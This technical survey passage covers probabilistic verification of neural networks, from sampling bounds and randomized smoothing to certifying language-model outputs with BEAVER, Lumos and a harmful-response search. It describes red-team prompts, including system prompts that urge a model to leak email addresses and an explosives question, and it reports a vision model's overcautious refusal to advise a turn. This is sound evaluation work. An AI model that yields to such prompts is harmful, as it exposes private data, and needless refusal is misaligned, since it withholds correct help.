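| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

A deterministic verifier would return "violated" for all three networks, although the third fails about 15 times as often as the second. Property 2 turned out to be a mistaken requirement, so none of these failure rates measures danger. The bounds tighten slowly. For two of the networks, running 60 times as long narrowed the interval only by a factor of 2.6.

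Computing the exact rate for uniform inputs is #P-complete. #P problems involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists, and researchers believe #P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. In practice, the running time depends most on the number of input variables. Boetius and colleagues checked demographic parity for networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With a network of only ten neurons, PV took less than half an hour for up to seven input variables, but with eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, it ran out of time after an hour. With four input variables, increasing the network to as many as 10,000 neurons made little difference. PV also ignores rounding errors in its own arithmetic, so its bounds are certain only if those errors are harmless.

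Better choices of where to split can help. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) run the network on random inputs, concentrate on those near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree's leaves are boxes that tend to follow the boundary, and a bound-propagation method then tries to prove each box safe or unsafe. The samples affect only where the splits go, so the bounds are still guaranteed.

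On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, they obtained intervals between 0.015 and 0.076 wide in 47 to 386 seconds. An earlier tool, ProbStar, gave a wider interval and took longer on every network, though it ran without a graphics processor. Even the new intervals can be too wide for a safety argument. For one network, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 7.6%. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the widths ranged from 0.08 to 0.65.

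Images have thousands of inputs, so *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on ReLUs instead. In the two-input network, a single split, on whether x₁ ≥ x₂, makes the margin linear in each piece. The failure rate is then the probability that x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0, which is exactly 1/12. But the pieces are no longer boxes, so their probabilities are easy to compute in two dimensions but very hard in thousands.

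Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks kept the required property with at least 95% probability when small, normally distributed noise was added to the input. The table shows the share of problems for which each approach reached a yes or no answer within 120 seconds. For BaB-prob, it shows the result for the better of two versions.

| Networks | Inputs | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (splits ReLUs) |
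|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.47% | 48.39% |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 30 | 41.50% | 99.79% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 33.33% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 7.00% | 57.00% |
| CIFAR-10, four hidden convolutional layers | 3,072 | 0% | 33.33% |

BaB-prob is sound and complete in theory, but these results are not certain, because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities of the pieces from random samples. Computing them exactly would have taken too long. The confidence level was above 99.99% on nearly all problems, but it is hard to see what the splitting adds when the method relies on sampling anyway. If 180 random inputs all satisfy the property, the failure rate is below 5% with 99.99% confidence, and running a network 180 times takes a fraction of a second. More samples are needed if some inputs fail, but only failure rates very close to 5%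 would be hard to classify as above or below it.

### Bounds from random samples

Sampling needs no access to the network's internals, and the number of samples does not depend on the size of the network or of its input. The certifier draws n independent inputs from the distribution and counts the failures, k. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly α:

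Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n samples. The confidence level is at least 1 − α for every n. The same method gives a lower limit, and the two limits form a Clopper–Pearson interval. Common approximations don't guarantee the stated confidence level and can be inaccurate when the sample is small or the rate is close to zero. Mu and Lim therefore recommend an exact test that uses the same sum with p = κ and certifies the tolerance if the sum is at most α.

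If there are no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing that the failure rate is below p then requires ln α / ln(1 − p) samples, or about 3/p for 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra samples. Cutting the chance of a wrong certificate from 5% to 0.1% takes 2.3 times as many samples, whereas showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

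When the true failure rate is close to the tolerance, the certifier needs more samples than the table lists. The true rate in the two-input example is 8.3%, so a typical draw of 300 samples contains 25 failures. The upper limit at 95% confidence is 11.5%, which is too high to certify a tolerance of 10%. With 83 failures in 1,000 samples, the limit is 9.9%, which is just low enough.

Sampling can give much tighter bounds than splitting. ACAS Xu network 4,3 has an exact failure rate of 1.43% under property 2, and PV's upper bound after an hour was 1.75%. If 100,000 random inputs produced 1,430 failures, the upper bound would be about 1.55% at 99.9% confidence. Running the network 100,000 times takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, or roughly a second on a desktop computer. Even if the certifier accepted only a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the bound would be below 1.7%.

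Boetius and colleagues nevertheless prefer guaranteed bounds for high-risk uses, because an unlucky draw cannot invalidate them. This advantage seems small for a failure rate of around 1%, since sampling can make the chance of an unlucky draw negligible with little computation. The case for splitting is stronger when failures must be extremely rare. Showing by sampling that a rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion samples without a failure, while a verifier can prove that large parts of the region contain no failures.

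### Guarantees for more than one input

Probabilistic robustness usually applies to the ball around one test image. Mu and Lim propose a measure for the whole data distribution, which they call tower robustness after the tower law for averages of averages. It is the probability that the network is correct at a random point in the ball around a random image, which is its accuracy on slightly noisy data. Verified robust accuracy estimates a lower bound on it, since a network that is correct throughout a ball is also correct at a random point in it.

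One motive for the new measure is to avoid choosing κ and α, which Mu and Lim consider confusing and a source of unfair comparisons. They derive bounds on tower robustness from the share of images that pass the test for probabilistic robustness, but these bounds can be very loose. If 90% of images pass with κ = 1% and α = 5%, the bounds are 80.1% and 99.9%. Direct sampling gives a much narrower interval. If the network correctly classifies 95% of 10,000 random points, each drawn from the ball around a different test image, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 94.6% to 95.4%.

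Dropping κ also loses information. A tower robustness of 99% could mean that the network fails on 1% of the changes around every image, or that it fails under every change to 1% of images, which would be much worse for whoever depends on those images. A test with a tolerance for each image can distinguish these cases.

A guarantee can also cover parts of a system's operating range. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) look for boxes of inputs in which a property nearly always holds. An engineer could use these boxes to keep a controller away from conditions in which it is unreliable. Their tool, RF-ProVe, trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 random inputs and keeps as candidates the boxes where every training sample has the property. It then draws new samples from each candidate box and discards the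 box if any of them fails. To show with 99.9% confidence that the property holds in at least 99.5% of a box, it needs 1,379 samples (ln 0.001 / ln 0.995, rounded up).

The table compares RF-ProVe with PREMAP, a tool whose boxes contain no failures. The first task uses networks for vertical collision avoidance, and the others use controllers from simulated control problems. Coverage is the estimated share of property-satisfying inputs that lie inside the boxes.

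| Task | PREMAP: boxes, coverage, time | RF-ProVe: boxes, coverage, time | Measured error in RF-ProVe's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s | 0.06% |
| Lunar Lander | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s | 0.3% |
| Dubins Rejoin | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s | 0.3% |

Without the fresh samples, the error rose to about 3.5% on the last two tasks, because a box can look perfect on the samples used to choose it. But RF-ProVe skips the fresh test if a box already contains 1,379 good training samples, even though the formula assumes that the box was fixed before the samples were drawn. The 99.9% confidence also applies to each box separately, so a few bad boxes could be accepted when there are many candidates. For 1,000 candidates, doubling the samples per box would be enough to make the confidence level apply to all of them together.

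### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it certifies local robustness, with no tolerated failures inside the ball. The guarantee applies to g, a smoothed version of the original network f. To classify x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the class that f is most likely to predict. The noise is therefore part of the classifier, whereas in probabilistic robustness it represents variation in real inputs. The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute the class probabilities exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates them.

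In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top class under noise, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so R is 1.16.

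The formula follows from how fast the probabilities can change when the input moves. If x moves a distance r, its noisy copies move with it. The top class loses probability fastest if its region has a flat edge at right angles to the movement, and its probability then falls from Φ(a) to Φ(a − r/σ), where a = Φ⁻¹(p_A). The other class's probability can rise at most from Φ(b) to Φ(b + r/σ), where b = Φ⁻¹(p_B). The two probabilities are equal when r = σ(a − b)/2, so no smaller change can alter the answer.

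In the two-input network, the decision boundary near (1, 0.5) is the line x₂ = 0, which is 0.5 away. With σ = 0.25, that distance is two standard deviations, so p_A is about 0.977 and p_B is about 0.023. The certified radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which equals the distance to the boundary.

In practice the certifier runs f on many noisy copies of the image, typically 100,000, and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to find a lower limit for p_A. It usually sets p_B to 1 − p_A. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit for p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies the maximum is about 2.5σ. A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so developers normally train f on noisy images and accept some loss of accuracy.

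Smoothing works with any network, however large, because it uses only the network's predictions. In 2019 it gave 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. LipNeXt, which is deterministic, reaches only 22.4% at radius 1, but it certifies an image by running the network once.

Smoothing is much less effective for L-infinity balls. The L2 radius of 1.16 covers an L-infinity radius of 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.76/255 on ImageNet, because the conversion divides by the square root of the number of input values. Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any noise that works for every possible f must have a typical size per value that grows in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of values. For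 CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ε√d is 1.74, while the values range only from 0 to 1. Unless the constant of proportionality is small, the noise would hide most of the image.

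## Guarantees for models whose outputs are random

Models such as language models and image generators draw random numbers to produce their outputs, and some of the possible outputs are usually bad. If a property has to hold for every draw, almost every such model fails, however rare the bad outputs are.

For example, let f = x + 0.1z, where x lies between 0 and 0.5 and the model draws z from a standard normal distribution. Since z can be arbitrarily large, f has no finite upper limit. But f can exceed 1 only if z exceeds 5, which happens with probability below 3 in 10 million.

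Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, argue that worst-case guarantees over a latent variable like z are conservative at best and often vacuous. They propose to require that

for every x in X, P(f(x, z) breaks the property) ≤ ε,

where only z is random. The guarantee still covers the worst x in the region, unlike probabilistic robustness, which averages over inputs.

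A simpler approach is to confine z to a box and use an ordinary verifier, as the VNN-COMP benchmark with the road-scene generator does. The proof doesn't cover draws outside the box, which are common when there are many latent variables. If a model has 100 latent variables and the box spans −3 to 3 in each, about 24% of draws fall outside.

### A bound for latent variables

Dvijotham and colleagues start from the box and account for the draws it leaves out. They write the property as a number that has to stay below zero, such as f − 1 in the example. The method has three steps:

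1. Choose a box for z and bound every layer's values for all x in X and all z in the box.
2. Use these bounds to find a linear function g + ν·z that is at least as large as the number in question, for all those x and z.
3. Compute the probability that the linear function is zero or more, and add the probability that z falls outside the box.

The last step is easy because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. The result is

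P(failure) ≤ Φ(g/‖ν‖) + P(z outside the box),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ‖ν‖ is the L2 length of ν. In the example, f − 1 is at most −0.5 + 0.1z, so g = −0.5, ‖ν‖ = 0.1 and the first term is Φ(−5), or about 2.9 in 10 million. Because f is already linear, the box can be infinitely wide and the second term disappears.

For a real network, a wide box makes the layer bounds loose and a narrow one leaves out too many draws. The method uses gradient descent to search for a good compromise. Every choice gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

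They tested this on a neural process, a network that learns a distribution over functions. Given a few points on an unknown curve, it draws z and returns a plausible curve. The training curves were cumulative distribution functions, which never fall and stay between 0 and 1. For each input interval of width 0.02, the researchers computed an upper limit that the output does not exceed with probability at least 99%, and a matching lower limit. Both limits rise from left to right, as expected for cumulative distribution functions.

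Rising limits do not prove that the curves themselves rise. The paper does formulate monotonicity, as a limit on the probability that f(x₁, z) ≥ f(x₂, z) when x₁ ≤ x₂. This condition fails trivially when x₁ = x₂, so a usable version needs a small gap or tolerance. That version would also cover only one pair of inputs at a time, and each pair could be in the right order for 99% of draws even if most of the curves dipped somewhere.

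### Functional multipliers

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, extend the idea to random inputs and to more general properties. Their specification is

for every input distribution p in a given set, ψ(output distribution under p) ≤ 0,

where ψ can be any function that turns the output distribution into a number. If the set contains one fixed input for each point of a norm ball, this covers local robustness for a random network. The set can also contain every noise distribution that satisfies certain limits, which is useful when an engineer knows roughly how noisy a sensor is but not the exact distribution. As for ψ, it might be the average confidence in some class minus the highest confidence allowed.

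The difficulty is that each layer turns one probability distribution into another, and tracking these distributions exactly is intractable. Berrada and colleagues get round it as follows:

1. Treat each layer's output distribution as a separate unknown, linked to the previous layer's distribution by the requirement that they be consistent.
2. Drop that requirement, but charge a price for inconsistency. A standard Lagrange multiplier makes the price proportional to the layer's output. A functional multiplier λ lets it be any function of the output.
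3. Maximise each layer's part of the total separately. For a middle layer, the maximum always occurs at a single value, so there is no need to search over distributions.
4. Add up the maxima. The total is an upper bound on ψ for any choice of λ, so a computer can adjust λ to lower it. A total of zero or less proves the specification.

When ψ is an average, the bound is exact if λ is the expected final result given the layer's current output. Computing this λ is as hard as the original problem, so in practice the researchers use simple forms of λ, mostly linear ones.

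They illustrate the method with a two-step random process. X₀ lies between −1 and 1, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ comes from a normal distribution centred on X₀², with variance 1, cut off at 0 and 1. The goal is an upper bound on the average of e^(−X₁). Considering only the possible values of X₁ gives a bound of 1, reached at X₁ = 0. With λ(x) = θx, the bound is

the maximum of e^(−x) − θx for x between 0 and 1, plus θ times the average of X₁.

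By their calculation, the best θ lowers the bound from 1 to 0.37, but this can't be a valid bound because the true value is 0.61. The calculation takes the average of X₁ to be X₀², which is always 1 here because a variance of 1 forces X₀ to be −1 or 1. Truncating the normal distribution lowers that average to 0.54. With the corrected average, the best linear multiplier gives a bound of 0.66. The error affects only this example, and the method still removes most of the gap between the bound and the true value.

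The main experiments use Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values. The network's prediction is its softmax output averaged over these weights. For a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST, functional multipliers raised verified robust accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6% at an L-infinity radius of 0.025. They also added about 520 seconds to the earlier method's running time of 16 seconds. For networks with two hidden layers, the gains were between 3 and 13 points at a radius of only 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level.

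Berrada and colleagues also certified dropout networks, which switch off random neurons on every run. The networks had to give unfamiliar images low confidence even after small changes. The score is the probability that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, so random guessing scores 50%. For their largest image classifier, the guaranteed score rose from 0% to 29.5%. This was the first nontrivial guarantee for that network, but it doesn't prove that the detector does better than random guessing. The score under an actual attack was 67.4%, so loose bounds may account for much of the shortfall.

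The method works only if every random quantity has a finite range, so the researchers cut off each weight's normal distribution at three standard deviations. In a network with 400,000 normally distributed weights, about 1,100 fall beyond that limit on a typical draw, so the proof covers almost none of the original network's draws.

### Later work on Bayesian neural networks

A guarantee for random weights can take two forms, which differ in the order of "for every input" and "with high probability":

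- For every x in X, the probability of drawing weights that fail at x is at most ε.
- With probability at least 1 − ε, the drawn weights work for every x in X.

Bounding the probability that a randomly drawn model fails anywhere in the input region is a stronger guarantee than bounding the probability of failure at each input separately. Suppose a model draws z uniformly between 0 and 1 and fails at every input within 0.01 of z. For any one input between 0 and 1, the probability of failure is at most 2%. But every draw fails at some input, so the probability of drawing a model that works everywhere is zero.

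The appropriate form depends on how the model runs. Berrada and colleagues prefer to put "for every input" first because a Bayesian neural network normally averages over many draws of its weights for each prediction. An engineer who draws one set of weights and deploys the resulting network needs the stronger form.

In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) bound both the stronger form, which they call probabilistic robustness (the weights are random, not the inputs), and "decision robustness", which concerns the averaged prediction. Their method randomly samples boxes of weights and uses bound propagation to check whether every network in a box is safe for every input in the region. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of drawing a safe network. Unlike the 2021 method, this doesn't require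 cutting off the weights' distributions. The bounds have no sampling error because the sampling only determines which boxes to check.

The approach becomes harder as networks grow, because a box needs a range for every weight. If each range contains 99% of that weight's probability, a box for 1,000 independent weights contains only 0.004% of the total. Wicker and colleagues verified key properties of collision-avoidance networks with about 5,000 parameters in under a second. The largest network for which they report useful results had 471,000 parameters. It distinguished two types of traffic sign and needed adversarial training. For one picture of a speed-limit sign, they proved that the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.81 for every image within an L-infinity radius of 2/255. For a nonsense sign, they proved that the probability of each class stays below 0.75, so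 a system could reliably treat that sign as unknown.

Later researchers improved the bounds. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) enlarges each safe box until the verifier can no longer prove it safe, and expands it further in directions that seem to have room, judging by the network's gradient. The resulting bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are up to 40% tighter than earlier ones. For the averaged prediction, *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and reports improvements of up to four orders of magnitude in both tightness and speed.

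### When the network computes the probabilities itself

Bounding the failure probability of a Bayesian neural network is hard because the network doesn't compute it, so a verifier has to add up the probability of all the weight settings that cause a failure. Other models compute the relevant probabilities every time they run. A softmax classifier, for example, outputs a probability for each class. If a system draws its answer from these probabilities, "the probability of a forbidden output is at most ε" is an ordinary condition on the network's outputs, and a verifier can prove it for every input in a region without sampling.

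Suppose the two-input network with scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) now draws its class from the softmax probabilities. If class 1 leads by a margin m, the probability of drawing class 2 is 1/(1 + eᵐ). In the ball of radius 0.3 around (1, 0.5), the smallest margin is 0.4, so the probability of drawing class 2 is at most 40.2% for every input in the ball. Lowering this limit to 1% would require a margin of at least ln 99, or about 4.6. With more than two classes, the same margin over a forbidden class still guarantees the limit, since the other classes can only reduce its probability.

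The output is random here, but the certificate has no confidence level, because the proof does not depend on any random draw.

Language models also compute the probabilities of their own outputs. They generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each run of the network gives the probability of every possible next token. If the answer is a single token, one run gives the exact probability of every answer. For longer responses, multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the exact probability of any particular response. The probability that the model produces a forbidden response is the sum of the probabilities of all forbidden responses, and there can be too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are nearly 10⁸³ sequences of 16 tokens.

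Sampling is needed only when this sum cannot be computed in full. Even then, adding up some of the terms gives proven bounds, because each term is exact. Verifiers for language models use this approach, though each proof covers a single prompt rather than a region of inputs.

### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that bounds the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt follows a rule. The rule can be any deterministic check of the finished response, from a search for forbidden words to a second neural network.

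BEAVER keeps a tree of partial responses and always works on the most probable one it has not yet resolved. If that response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once and adds all the possible next tokens to the tree. If it is finished, BEAVER checks it against the rule. The probability of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the responses found acceptable, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those found to break the rule.

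In an invented example from the paper, a user asks for a command that lists all files, including hidden ones, and the rule forbids commands such as "rm", which deletes files. BEAVER resolves four responses:

| Response | Probability | Verdict | Bounds on an acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | acceptable | 0.30 to 1 |
| ls | 0.18 | acceptable | 0.48 to 1 |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | acceptable | 0.58 to 1 |
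| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | breaks the rule | 0.58 to 0.91 |

This takes eight runs of the model. The remaining probability of 0.33 belongs to less probable responses that BEAVER has not resolved. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial response per run can resolve everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs than BEAVER.

The experiments used five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the privacy task, a response breaks the rule if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. In the code task, it breaks the rule if a pattern-based detector finds insecure C or C++ code. In the toxicity task, it breaks the rule if the Detoxify classifier gives any part of it a score of at least 0.5. A prompt counts as risky if the bounds prove that more than 10% of responses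 break the rule, safe if they prove that at most 10% do, and undecided otherwise. The table gives the number of prompts in each category out of 300.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
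| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The privacy results are mostly decisive because responses are at most 16 tokens long and a few addresses have most of the probability. The code and toxicity tasks allow 32 tokens, and many of their prompts remain undecided. Each task took about two minutes per prompt on high-end graphics processors.

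BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on the toxicity task as a baseline that draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. That baseline is weak because it ignores how often each response comes up. With a budget of 2,500 runs, ordinary sampling can generate 78 responses of 32 tokens, and 13 violations among them would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate exceeds 10%. BEAVER's real advantage over ordinary sampling is that its verdict on a prompt doesn't depend on random draws.

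BEAVER's bounds are too wide to establish that violations are very rare. To save time, it discards improbable tokens and counts them as unresolved. In the two longer tasks, this leaves an average of about 2% of the probability unresolved, no matter how much else it resolves. Lowering the probability at which it stops tenfold takes five to seven times as many runs. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, two such reductions narrowed the average gap between the bounds only from 0.39 to 0.15.

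The method is also limited by its short responses and its need for the model's token probabilities, which outsiders can't access for most commercial models. The results apply to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unaltered, whereas deployed systems often adjust them to favour likely tokens. The results also depend on the rule. For example, the privacy prompts show five names with their addresses and ask for a sixth address, so a model may produce a listed address by guessing from the pattern, without having memorised it.

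Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and there are too many possible chains to sum over. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task and used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow each chain. On the code task, among chains whose draft code passed the insecurity check, BEAVER proved that the answer was risky for 22% in one model and 49% in another. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the problem arises, so reading the chain would not have revealed it.

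### Rare harmful responses

BEAVER works through responses from the most to the least probable, so it would never reach one with a probability of one in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) searches for such responses directly. Its method computes the average difference between the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt. The search then favours partial responses that are fairly probable and whose activations point in the harmful direction. This direction isn't guaranteed to be a good guide, but soundness doesn't depend on it. The method adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses it finds, and the sum is a proven lower bound on the probability of harm.

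The experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and gave each method a budget of 1,000 tokens. One prompt to Llama 3.2 3B was a question about how to make an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. At temperature 1, the search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so its 95% confidence interval ran from zero to about 5%. For a similar prompt to Phi-4, the proven lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion.

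These two bounds differ greatly in practical significance. If each prompt were sent a billion times, the bounds would guarantee, on average, at least about 400 harmful responses from Llama but only 0.00002 from Phi-4. A positive lower bound is unremarkable in itself, since softmax gives every token some probability. The comparison is also unfair to sampling, because 1,000 tokens yielded as few as 11 complete responses from Phi-4, which were unlikely to reveal anything rare.

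The method can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the harmful responses it misses could have any total probability. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using two models. BEAVER proved more prompts risky in every case. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, it proved 47 prompts risky, compared with 20 for the other method. However, the test used a threshold of 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harms.

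### Who chooses the prompts

A proof about one prompt is of little use to someone who wants to release a model. To cover more prompts, researchers usually draw them at random from a distribution, check each one and compute a confidence interval for the whole distribution. Nazeri and colleagues leave this to future work, but Wadhwa and colleagues do it with 300 prompts per task. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky, at 95% confidence. For toxicity, the lower limits range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

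The upper limits can understate the risk, because undecided prompts count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the interval is 14% to 23%, based on 54 risky prompts out of 300. Another 104 were undecided, so up to 158 of the 300, more than half, could be risky. The interval shows that the model is at least somewhat unsafe but doesn't limit how unsafe it is.

The researchers chose the distributions. For the privacy task, they combined 50 requests with 200 variations of a system prompt that urges the model to output the missing address without caveats. The resulting 10,000 prompts are all adversarial, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter a leak. A different set of jailbreaks would give a different percentage, and each percentage could be correct for its own distribution.

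*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for making these choices explicit. A specification in Lumos is a short program that draws random prompts, sends them to a model and judges the responses. The programmer defines the possible scenarios as a graph, for example with nodes for a car, a barrier and rain, and sets the probability of each. Lumos then computes the confidence interval. It treats the model as a black box, so it also works with models whose weights are secret.

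In one application, the program generated driving scenes in a simulator and tested two older vision-language models, each with 7 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about the scenes. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

| Question | Llava, clear | Llava, rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
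| Is it necessary to stop here? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

The models always gave their most probable answer, so all the randomness came from the scenes. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the 3–10% as a critical safety failure. But the right answer to that question is always "yes", and in the example they show, Qwen2-VL advised against turning because of poor visibility. Such excessive caution could cause trouble in traffic, but Llava's advice not to stop with a barrier directly ahead is more worrying.

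Overall accuracy depends on both the model and the weights the program gives to different kinds of scene. Qwen2-VL answered the right-turn question correctly in 83.2% of clear scenes and 6% of rainy ones. Its accuracy would be about 45% under a specification with equal numbers of each, and about 75% under one with rain in a tenth of the scenes.

Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with an earlier version of BEAVER. They wrote ten privacy specifications, each of which puts random adversarial instructions before one request for an email address, and drew 50 prompts from each. At 95% confidence, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of not leaking an address were 0.52 and 0.76 for Qwen3-4B, and 0.39 and 0.90 for Llama-3.2-3B. This means that Qwen3-4B leaks an address at least 24% of the time on average on these prompts.

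When they instead generated one response per prompt with each model's default settings, the interval for the probability of not leaking was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models, which puts the leak rate at 6% or less. They attribute the difference to the settings, because BEAVER's bounds describe the model's unaltered token probabilities. If so, the certified figure for Qwen3-4B is at least four times the leak rate that a user with the default settings would see.

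## Whether norm-ball certificates make a model secure

According to Brau and colleagues, a new defence against adversarial examples usually resists known attacks, but stronger or better-tuned attacks later weaken it. A certificate covers every change in the norm ball, including those that no attack has found. Mangal and colleagues therefore argue that certification is a way out of this "cat-and-mouse game".

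Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that norm-ball certificates do not yet make a model secure. They object that an input can be certified even if the model misclassifies it or an attacker has already altered it, that attackers can make changes that fall outside the ball, and that certified radii are often too small to cover every change people can't see. They also worry that certificates could help attackers and that the word "guarantee" could mislead users.

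### Training, evaluation and use

Some of these objections apply to one use of certification and not to another. Mangal and colleagues distinguish three.

Certified training builds a certifier, or a heuristic that makes certification easier, into the training loss. This alone guarantees nothing, because the finished network must still be certified.

Evaluation before release measures verified robust accuracy on images the network has not seen. The result is a measure of average performance under attack and does not show whether the next input is safe.

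With certification at the time of use, a system answers only if the incoming input passes the check. This is the only use of certification that protects an individual decision.

Mangal and colleagues think certification is useful mainly when the network has been trained for it. On other networks, fast certifiers give loose bounds and exact ones take too long.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that always gives the same answer. Every input to it can be certified at any radius, including inputs it misclassifies and inputs someone has tampered with. They call the general problem "detection without distinction".

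Brau and colleagues concede that a certificate of correctness would require the true label at the time of use, and that they know of no method that comes close to providing it.

The theorem on certification at the time of use does not require the true label. If an attacker moves an original input x₀ by at most ε to make x, and the system certifies x at radius ε, then x₀ lies in the certified ball around x, so the network gives both inputs the same class.

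This result assumes that the certifier is sound and that the attacker moved the input by no more than ε. The certificate does not show whether anyone altered x, but it guarantees that an alteration within that limit did not change the network's answer. If the answer for x₀ was wrong, the answer for x is also wrong.

Mangal and colleagues state the theorem's conclusion as "x is not an adversarial example", which is true only if an adversarial example has to change the network's prediction. Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier doesn't contradict the theorem, because no attack ever changes its prediction, but it does show that an unchanged prediction can be worthless.

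Attackers who exceed ε are a more serious problem. The two-input network from earlier, with scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), assigns (1, 0.5) to class 1. An attacker who lowers x₂ by 1 reaches (1, −0.5), where the scores are 0.5 and 1.5 and the network predicts class 2. The certified L2 radius at this new point is 0.5, so a system that requires a certified radius of at least 0.3 accepts the wrong answer.

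The check still forces the attacker to make a larger change. If the original input has robust radius R and the system requires radius ε, the ball around the original can't overlap the ball around an accepted adversarial input, because the network gives them different classes. The attacker therefore has to move the input by at least R + ε, which is 0.8 in this example. Without the check, anything over 0.5 is enough. How much security this adds depends on whether the larger change is any harder to make or hide.

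### Verified robust accuracy as a lower bound

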